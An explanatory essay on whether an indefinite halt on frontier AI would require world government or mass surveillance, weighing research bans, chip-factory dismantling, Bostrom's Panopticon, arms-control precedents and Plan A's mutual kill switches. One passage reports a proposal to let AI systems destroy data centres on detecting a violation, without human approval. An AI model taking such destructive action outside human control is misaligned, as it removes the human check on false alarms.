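American law already restricts some dangerous knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose or use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone.

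The nuclear doctrine is the closer model for a ban on AI research, because it covers ideas that people develop privately. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. The best chance for a ruling came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

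The patent law would catch much less, because it relies on inventors bringing their work to the patent office, and AI researchers can post a paper or code without asking anyone. American controls on cryptography are also a warning. Export rules classed it as a weapon and held back its wider use until 1996, but strong encryption later became an ordinary part of phones and web browsers.

Scher and colleagues also give gentler examples. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. An international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Paying AI researchers to change fields would be much less oppressive than threatening them with prison, but many of them now earn far more than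 a government would normally pay.

### Publishing methods or hiding them

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. Companies would have to publish their research, although they would keep their finished models private. The AI Futures Project hopes that companies would have less incentive to race if none could keep a discovery to itself, and that power would be spread among more of them. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Regulators would separately try to slow algorithmic progress and block the most dangerous kinds.

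The obvious drawback is that secret projects could read the same papers. A participant discussing the AI Futures Project's launch post points out that companies would still want to make discoveries first, and that people might use published methods to improve the open-weight models they already have. Another participant says that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has accepted that transparency alone would not be enough and that most of the slowing must come from regulation.

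One critic in that discussion wants much wider secrecy. Only researchers with security clearance would learn about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. The critic notes that the US government has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War, but wants to go much further with AI. Ideally, the critic would have governments close the AI companies and make it illegal to fund AI research or train new researchers.

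Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that limits on speech are generally harmful. He remained open to them if they had enough political support and someone found a way to reduce the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if the secret laboratories found a very efficient route to superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could secretly use it. The critic answered that secrecy would still be better than publication, but gave a 95 percent chance of human extinction within three years of such a discovery, which implies that secrecy would do little more than gain some time.

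Publishing improvements seems the better choice for a ten-year slowdown that lets many companies keep working under supervision. It makes little sense for an indefinite halt, because each published improvement would make dangerous AI more feasible on machines that nobody inspects.

### Stage 4: stopping or reversing progress in chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. A more efficient chip needs less electricity for the same work, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find. Officials might also restrict research on consumer hardware if it became too good at training AI. Companies could keep making existing AI chips, up to any limit the Council set.

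Monitoring this research would involve a much larger industry. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at the main hardware companies, though only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They suggest governments might monitor the companies and leave most individuals alone, since a small group could hardly build an advanced chip factory.

Others would get rid of the chip factories. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* made an early case for targeting them. (Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years.) Branwen wanted to delay brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which would require enormous computing power. Branwen argued that governments could do this by regulating chip factories, because further progress in chips depends on a small number of extremely expensive ones.

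*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, which goes further than Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres. The leading companies in the supply chain are in the United States and a few allied places, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, so a handful of governments could close most of the industry.

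The AI Futures Project lists an indefinite shutdown, called Plan S, among its options, and Kokotajlo has said it might even be better than Plan A. The usual objection is that the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume. In response, one participant in the discussion of the project's launch post proposes that governments destroy many of the existing AI chips, the chip factories and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the teams that understand them. The participant expects that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new agreement.

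This participant has little faith in regulating ideas. In an imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new technique, foreign regulators spend months asking for details, and competitors copy it before anyone decides whether it is dangerous. The participant thinks such regulation could slow progress by at most a factor of two, whereas officials can count factories and machines. This is a good argument for controlling hardware, but people could still look for better methods on the computers that remained.

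One planner objected that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would be much more valuable once everyone else had destroyed theirs. Its owner might improve its methods for years and then automate AI research while other countries were still negotiating. The participant replied that spies would probably discover such a project, that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would not want to start one, and that AI chips mostly break after about five years. Another contributor doubted that fear would be enough, because each government could still gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed.

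Destroying the extreme ultraviolet machines would push consumer electronics back to older designs, because chip makers also use them to make the processors in recent phones and laptops. The participant who proposed the plan expected no huge effects outside the AI industry, which seems too optimistic. Governments would also have to pay or override some of the world's most valuable companies. People could keep the computers they had, and nobody would need to inspect them, but this is the first stage at which ordinary buyers would clearly notice the halt.

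Scher and colleagues considered dismantling chip factories but decided against it. They accept that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give other countries time to intervene. But they think governments can track chips well enough to keep the benefits of existing AI, so their plan stops partway through this stage. It freezes chip technology but keeps the factories. Alexander would stop sooner. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that completely halting the progress of chips and methods could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown, so he prefers to use the time a limited agreement provides.

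### Stage 5: watching ordinary computers and their users

None of these planners would monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". They would restrict research so that such monitoring never becomes necessary. The AI Futures Project expects to have safe superintelligence before home computers matter, and those who would dismantle the factories hope to keep computing power scarce.

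Each of these defences could fail. If someone found a way to train dangerous AI on a few gaming cards, governments would have to choose between abandoning the halt and controlling those cards. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Critics expect governments to keep the halt and extend their powers.

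Governments could start by registering powerful consumer graphics cards, as some countries register guns. That would show who owned a card but not how the owner used it. Next, they would need to know which programs people ran, perhaps through remote attestation. Attestation identifies programs but not what people do with them, so governments would also have to read people's code and data. In the United States, police normally need a warrant, based on evidence about a particular person or place, before they search a home computer. A system that checked every computer all the time would remove that requirement for nearly everyone.

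The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in 2019, which he called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear around their neck a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. People could take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system would blur intimate body parts, and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them.

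Bostrom was considering what could protect civilisation if a new technology, not necessarily AI, let almost anyone destroy a city with ordinary materials. A halt on AI would need less than the Panopticon as long as officials could find forbidden work by examining computers. The Panopticon would matter to a halt if people could build dangerous AI on machines that officials had no other way to check.

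Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year for today's population. He used $140 as a price at which the system would become affordable, not as an estimate of what it would have cost to build in 2019. He thought falling prices for cameras, data storage and AI might soon make it practical.

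Bostrom argued that such surveillance, combined with strong global governance, would protect against a wide range of disasters, and that the case for both grows stronger the more likely those disasters are. He also warned that it could help despots or an intolerant majority. He did not try to fully weigh the arguments against it, or say overall whether anyone should build it.

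## Would it take a world government?

According to step 4 of the argument, a lasting halt needs an authority that can reach every country. As long as a dangerous training run takes thousands of AI chips, a coalition of the United States, China and the few other places that make advanced chips could probably hold everyone else back for about ten years. Such a coalition would fall well short of a world government. If a few ordinary computers became enough for such a run, every state would have to police its own residents, and the authority needed to compel states that refused would be a world government.

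### The holdout problem

A halt fails if a single state can finish the work alone, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the states that had stopped as much as the one that built it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem on an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least willing landowner. Climate agreements depend less on every country taking part, because one country that keeps burning coal makes the damage worse but doesn't cancel the benefit of the others' cuts.

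Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else remained free to continue, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the leading models of the day, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

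The number of states capable of breaking the halt matters as much as its length. Suppose each of n such states independently has a chance p of breaking it in any year. The chance that at least one does so within t years is then 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t). If p is 1 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of a breach within ten years is 18 percent with two states and 63 percent with ten. With ten states, a breach within fifty years is almost certain. Controls on chips keep n small, but n grows as AI methods come to need less computing power.

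Browne's argument for a ban that every state could accept depends on all of them seeing the danger. But governments may disagree about the danger, or believe that their own engineers could control AI that others could not.

### Policing people and governing states

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* separates two abilities that people often lump together as world government. Preventive policing is a state's ability to stop individuals and small groups on its own territory before they do serious harm. Global governance is the ability to solve problems between states, even when vital security interests are involved. Bostrom suspects that future inventions might devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at one or both, though he treats this as an open question.

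Preventing some dangers would take only one of the two. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, states would need a way to restrain one another, but each could already control its own army. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create this situation.

Other dangers would require both surveillance within states and enforcement between them. Bostrom imagines a biological discovery that would let one person start a pandemic and kill billions. Every state would have to watch its residents closely enough to stop that person, and some states would refuse. He likens a state that refuses to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy. Other states might therefore have to force one of the freest and best-governed countries in the world to spy on its people.

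Frontier AI is now mainly a problem between states. A government can find the large data centres on its territory and give their owners orders, so the hard part is getting rival governments to do the same. If one gaming card became enough for frontier AI, the problem would resemble the pandemic example.

### What each arrangement could enforce

| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | What happens to a state that refuses |
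|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty | The states that sign | Nothing, unless other states choose to punish it |
| Coalition led by the US and China | Those two governments, perhaps with others later | It loses access to chips, then faces sanctions, then attempts to disrupt its AI projects |
| Threatened sabotage | Each powerful state for itself | Rivals attack any project that frightens them enough |
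| World government | A central body | The central body compels it |

Countries can usually leave an ordinary arms treaty, as they can the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. Such a treaty can still work if all its members want the halt and mainly need proof that the others are complying.

Scher and colleagues prefer a coalition. They expect the United States and China to persuade nearly all other states to join, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would stop AI chips and chip-making supplies from reaching outsiders, and could add visa bans and economic sanctions. If a state still kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt that work.

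Disruption could range from a cyberattack to an air raid. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. A small state would probably take that threat seriously. Carrying it out against a nuclear-armed state such as Russia could start a nuclear war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would have states restrain one another through threats, without a common authority. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this.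 The three think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

Sabotage has usually delayed a programme without ending it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. A few years might matter a great deal to a government that wanted only a ten-year delay. But the threat of sabotage sets no common limit, so rivals could keep advancing side by side, and it works only against projects that spies can find.

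Plan A includes a similar threat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the plan's proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each government could easily destroy the other's. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, but these data centres could not, so Friedman fears a government might seize or destroy them during a false alarm.

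No world government exists, but Bostrom points out that a sufficiently dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Either one would tempt people seeking power to try to take control of it.

### Would outsiders be living under one anyway?

For states that never joined, the coalition would come close to the definition of a world government given at the start. Its Executive Council would set limits for countries that had no vote on them and punish those that exceeded them. The United States and China could each block any decision, so the Council could never act against either. The arrangement would be an ordinary agreement between those two countries and something more like a government over the other 190 or so, though only on one subject.

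How much a halt would impose on countries outside the coalition would depend on what it had to control. If controls on chip factories and data centres were enough, the coalition could mostly rely on refusing to sell AI chips to those countries. That would be an embargo, which states often impose on one another and which is not usually called world government. If the coalition had to ban research, it would be telling universities in those countries what they could study. Controlling ordinary computers would mean demanding that foreign police search their own citizens' homes.

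International law already has a partial precedent. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, though most states had no vote on it. Few people call the Council a world government, partly because it has done little to punish states that comply slowly. The United States and China hold two of its five vetoes, so if Britain, France, Russia and enough of the temporary members joined them, the Council could make limits on AI binding in the same way. This would give the coalition a firmer legal basis, but powerful states would still have to enforce the limits.

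### What arms control has achieved

In June 1946 the United States proposed something close to a world government for atomic energy. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage all the dangerous work, starting with the uranium mines, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, later vetoed the plan in the Security Council, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

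A treaty on chips could fail for the same reason. The leading country wants controls in place before it gives anything up, and the country behind suspects that the controls will keep it behind. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because many countries have uranium but very few can make advanced chips. Knowledge may be harder to control. Bostrom notes that spies helped the Soviet bomb project, but that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

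The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has not disarmed despite years of sanctions.

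Inspectors who can measure something physical, as they could with chips, may therefore catch a cheat many years before the cheat succeeds. Stopping the cheat can be harder. American pressure ended weapons programmes in South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s, but both relied on the United States for protection. The world has been able to live with a North Korean bomb, but if supporters of a halt are right about superintelligence, a single failure to stop a cheat would be fatal.

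Nuclear knowledge spread more easily than nuclear weapons. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya had designs and many of the parts, but it never came close to a bomb and gave up its programme in December 2003. Centrifuges were still hard to build after their designs had leaked. Once small computers were enough to develop advanced AI, people who knew how to do it would face no similar obstacle.

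The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

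The ban on biological weapons is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research, because the forbidden work looks much like medical research and can be done in an ordinary laboratory. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes interviews, auditors and asylum for whistleblowers. These measures might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme years earlier, since so many people knew about it, but they would be much less useful against a dozen researchers. A secret data centre would be easier to find than either the Soviet programme or a group that small.

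### Could real governments carry out Plan A?

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that it treats the United States and China as single actors that can do whatever they decide. Private companies own the American laboratories and data centres. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. China's government can direct companies, land and electricity much more easily, but it is poorly suited to allowing independent audits or truthfully disclosing work linked to its military. In Friedman's view, the plan assumes that each country has the strengths of both systems and that a government can do anything if it is frightened enough.

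The terms would also be a problem. Plan A would attract China by sharing methods and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections could show whether states were keeping to a deal, but they could not make its terms acceptable. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have demands of their own.

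The AI Futures Project has partly conceded the point. Friedman reports that it presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast, and that its individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. To make up for governments' lack of expertise, they would have independent evaluators analyse what companies disclose. In their published FAQ, they suggest that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once the stakes become evident.

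Outside evaluators would provide knowledge but not legal authority. China's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled themselves. But Friedman may underrate how far governments will go when they are afraid. The United States ended civilian car production within three months of entering the Second World War. Still, a government can more easily give orders to its own factories during a war than let a rival inspect them for ten years.

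Friedman would begin with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing so far look more like this gradual approach than preparations for a halt. In September, the two governments agreed to begin regular talks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

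The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

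The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, urged UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, but the United States and China did not.

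They did not sign the Paris Call of 9 November either, although Bessent took part in the meeting that produced it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories. By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign.

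On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, five weeks before his term ended. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A year would be quick even for a risk-management framework, which would fall short of a halt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature seven years after the UN General Assembly first called for such a treaty.

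The Barbados summit also showed why some states might hold out. Participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries basic computing power, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could use shared pools for permitted work, and inspectors could monitor them. But governments that feel they have barely begun to benefit from AI may resent a limit set by the two leaders.

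### How compute and time change the answer

If dangerous AI needs a large data centre and the halt has to last about ten years, step 4 is too strong. The United States, China and the chip-making countries could deny everyone else the necessary hardware. They would need to keep their own agreement and occasionally threaten an outsider. A few small violations would probably not matter.

A longer halt would be harder even if the computing requirement stayed high. More countries would learn to make advanced chips, and the coalition would have to admit them or control their factories. Governments would also change many times. If the AI Futures Project's estimated risk of 48 percent over ten years continued at the same rate, the chance of collapse or serious impairment would reach 86 percent after thirty years and 96 percent after fifty. The rate might fall as the agreement became established,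 as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. But that treaty has lasted despite North Korea's departure, and a permanent halt could not survive one such departure. The coalition would therefore need lasting power over every state that could build a large data centre, though not over every person with a computer.

The computing requirement is unlikely to stay high on its own. At recent rates of progress, one gaming card could repeat today's frontier training runs in six to ten years. Unless a long halt also slowed research, it would turn into the harder case, in which a few ordinary computers are enough. The coalition could then no longer stop holdouts by denying them chips. It would have to make roughly 190 governments supervise their own people, and replace or coerce any government that refused. Step 4 is therefore right about an indefinite halt under those conditions.

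Even a world government might fail at that point. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The US government could have closed every physics department in the country, but he expects the secret would have leaked or scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves. A world government could close the foreign departments too, but it would still have to find everyone who already knew the secret or could work it out.

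## What else could the powers be used for?

An authority strong enough to enforce a halt could use its powers for other ends, as stated in step 5 of the argument. Some of the most dangerous uses would become possible early. Governments that controlled only AI chips and data centres could already switch off a rival's computers or keep the best AI for themselves. Reading everyone's files and censoring ordinary programs would mostly require control of home computers. It is harder to say how likely officials are to abuse such powers, because some similar powers have expanded greatly while others have stayed narrow for decades.

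### Reading private communications and work

At stage 5, the access that let officials check home computers for AI training would also show them letters, medical records and business plans.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* predicts that the exposure would begin much earlier, in the data centres of stage 1, where Plan A would let governments tap nearly all use of AI and read it as ordinary text.

Plan A does offer consumers "zero data retention", meaning that an AI company keeps no record of their questions or the answers. But it would cap the computing power for this at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion would offer none. If companies filled all three caps, about one part in a million of the computing power would be fully private. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a plausible rate for a medium-sized model,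 that could still give a billion people about 8,600 tokens a day each. But those chips could not also do the world's accounting, engineering and research, so most commercial work would have weaker protection.

The critic also notes that Plan A has an elaborate threat to keep each government in the deal, but nothing similar to make either government respect privacy. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that every alternative except a complete shutdown would lead to worse surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. They also said that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, which makes the low caps hard to defend.

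Companies already read some of these conversations. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a ChatGPT user's violent messages to the police. The company decided against it, and months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Canada. Scott Alexander argues that Plan A's rule on data retention would give consumers more privacy than they have now. He may be right about the chips under the first cap. On other chips, a tap on the hardware would let American police get records without asking the company. Now they usually have to request particular records and give a reason, and the company can object.

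### Censoring programs and publications

From stage 3, officials can forbid people to publish or teach certain AI research, and they could use that power to censor embarrassing work. For example, a study showing that a government's own AI was unsafe might well describe restricted methods. If an official banned the study, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was its methods or its findings, because they could not read it.

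To censor programs, a government would need the approved-software lists of stage 5, which Doctorow warned about. Apple already decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, partly to protect them from malicious software. In 2017 it obeyed the Chinese government and removed from its Chinese store apps that let people get around internet censorship. In September 2021 Apple and Google withdrew a voting guide by allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute their local employees. Both governments used controls that the companies had already built for another purpose.

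From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* expects this kind of pressure as early as stage 1. The article attacks a 2023 proposal to regulate advanced AI models and predicts that regulators could end up deputising AI companies to censor individuals. Its title is a wild exaggeration, and the article concedes that the proposal targets AI and hardware companies and leaves normal users alone. But the mechanism is plausible, because a government that can refuse a company permission to train its next model can put strong pressure on the company over how its current model answers questions about politics.

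### Switching off other people's computers

The halting switches in Plan A belong to stage 1. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. The planners call these switches and the exposed data centres in Canada and Mongolia "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

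*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that this would let each government cripple the other's economy for any reason. China might depend less on AI chips than the United States and decide that a mutual shutdown would leave it ahead. An unstable president might trigger a shutdown on impulse. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might also be a disputed judgment by experts, whereas radar can show whether nuclear missiles are in the air. It also finds no procedure in the plan for settling disputes before they lead to a shutdown. In the plan's own example, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until one gives way.

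Daniel Kokotajlo answered the worry about misuse in an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argued that whoever used the switch would have to expect retaliation, so using it over a tariff or a failed trade deal would do them far more harm than good. He wants governments to treat the switch as a last resort and to handle lesser disagreements with ordinary diplomacy.

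This answer works only if each government would lose more in a mutual shutdown than the most it could gain by using the switch for some unrelated purpose, but less than the harm it expects from the other side's forbidden AI project. If the loss is too small, a government can gain more than it loses by abusing the switch. If the loss is too large, a government will not use the switch even to enforce the deal.

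Forethought thinks L would probably be too large. A country that broke the deal could rebuild quickly with its chip factories and robots, so the other side would have to destroy those too. By then, they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that any government would do this. By the same reasoning, a threat to do it over tariffs would not be believable either.

But governments have gained from threats they badly wanted to avoid carrying out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States got Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and the Soviet Union got American missiles out of Turkey, at some risk of a nuclear war that neither wanted. A switch that could stop a few chips at a time would be even more tempting, because stopping one company's chips for an hour would do little damage and would probably bring only a small reprisal. Kokotajlo's defence is much stronger for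 a switch that can only stop everything.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable and stop a president from using it in a trade dispute, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

More governments might gain this kind of leverage as the arrangement grew. Kokotajlo expects Canada and Mongolia to welcome foreign data centres partly because they would then be able to destroy the centres. Friedman complains that the plan treats such countries as convenient locations, although each would bargain for its own interests. Even under the joint control described in the MIRI draft, the two leading powers could act together against everyone else.

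Governments could also use the power against opponents at home, since each would license its own data centres. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for five days during mass protests, mainly by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government that could stop data centres from serving particular customers could cut off its opponents while leaving its supporters' services running.

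### Keeping the permitted AI for the rulers

Whoever decides which AI projects may go ahead can favour friends, so this use also becomes possible at stage 1. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent from arms control, since it allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to acquire any. Under a strict halt, the rulers could legally reserve the best existing models for themselves, but they would have to cheat to build stronger ones. Plan A would allow AI to improve for a decade, so privileged access would be worth more each year.

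In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one participant gives a general reason to expect this. For every plan that avoids concentrating power, a very similar plan gives the extra power to the governments and companies in charge. The participant argues that they would always prefer the second plan, so only a complete shutdown is safe. "Always" is too strong, because those in charge are not a single group. The American Congress, the Chinese Communist Party and a dozen rival companies could not all have exclusive control, and each would have reasons to stop the others from getting it. But two governments could use the draft treaty's council to agree to shut out everyone else.

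Podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse Plan A. He called the suggestion "totally false". He thinks the main route to an AI dictatorship is explosive progress that gives one company or government an army of superintelligent machines before anyone else has a comparable one. Without such progress, a six-month lead would not be enough to take over a country. Publishing how companies train their models would also make it harder to hide instructions that favour a politician or an owner.

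These are good reasons to prefer Plan A to a race. They are weaker grounds for predicting what a government would do once it had the powers, because it could keep the licensing and drop the publication. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open-weight models without the compensating rules, and that worry applies to the whole plan.

### Preventing any later change of government

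Lock-in would use all the powers at once, and complete lock-in belongs to stage 5. Bostrom describes preventive policing mainly as a way to stop acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, such as releasing a deadly virus. But his High-tech Panopticon would detect a secret political meeting as easily as a secret laboratory, so the same capacity would work just as well against acts that most people support but the rulers have outlawed. Under many governments, these include organising an opposition.

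Surveillance on its own has not kept governments in power. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. The government knew a lot about its opponents, but it could not count on enough people to shoot them. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces held their fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

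Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that automation would remove this protection. Officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order or report it to the public, and most soldiers would never fire on civilians. A commander with a fully automated army would not need their consent. If Fisher is right, lock-in might come well before stage 5. Rulers who kept the best permitted AI for themselves could use it to replace the police officers and soldiers who might disobey, without having to inspect home computers.

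The danger is greatest if the authority covers the whole world. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure if the wrong people captured it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten independent governments has a 10 percent chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. The chance that all ten do, leaving everyone under tyranny, is one in ten billion. With a single world government that has the same 10 percent chance, it is one in ten. The average number of victims is the same either way, but people under a world tyranny would have nowhere to flee and no foreign state to help them or outlast the regime. Real governments influence one another, so the actual difference would be smaller. A coalition that controlled only AI chips would be much easier to resist than a world government with an army.

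### When the holders stretch their own powers

The best-documented recent case of function creep is Section 702, which was added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets American intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person, including messages exchanged with Americans. FBI staff may search this material for an American's name, but normally only if they have specific reasons to expect to find foreign intelligence.

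The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) that auditors found few problems at first, but that improper searches rose sharply from about 2016. In 2018 the court that supervises the programme ruled that the FBI's searches violated the law and the Constitution. Even so, FBI staff went on to search, without adequate grounds, for people arrested in the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Broukhim and Jovanovic (2023) report in *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* that a court opinion from April 2022 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches. The judges warned that they might substantially limit how many FBI officials had access.

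Much of this was carelessness. Many employees misunderstood the rule. The software included the foreign intelligence data in every search unless the user opted out, and one mistaken decision could launch a batch of thousands of searches. Officials enforcing a halt could make similar careless mistakes, searching a large store of data just because it was available.

The FBI later made staff opt in, write down their reasons and get approval for batch searches, and in 2024 Congress required approval for every search about an American. The official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. It puts compliance at 98.9 percent, which would mean about 80 improper searches a year at the 2025 level. The inspector general credited outside oversight with exposing the abuses, but could not conclude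 from a single year of data that they had ended entirely. The FBI's audit office was short of staff and due to lose its separate status.

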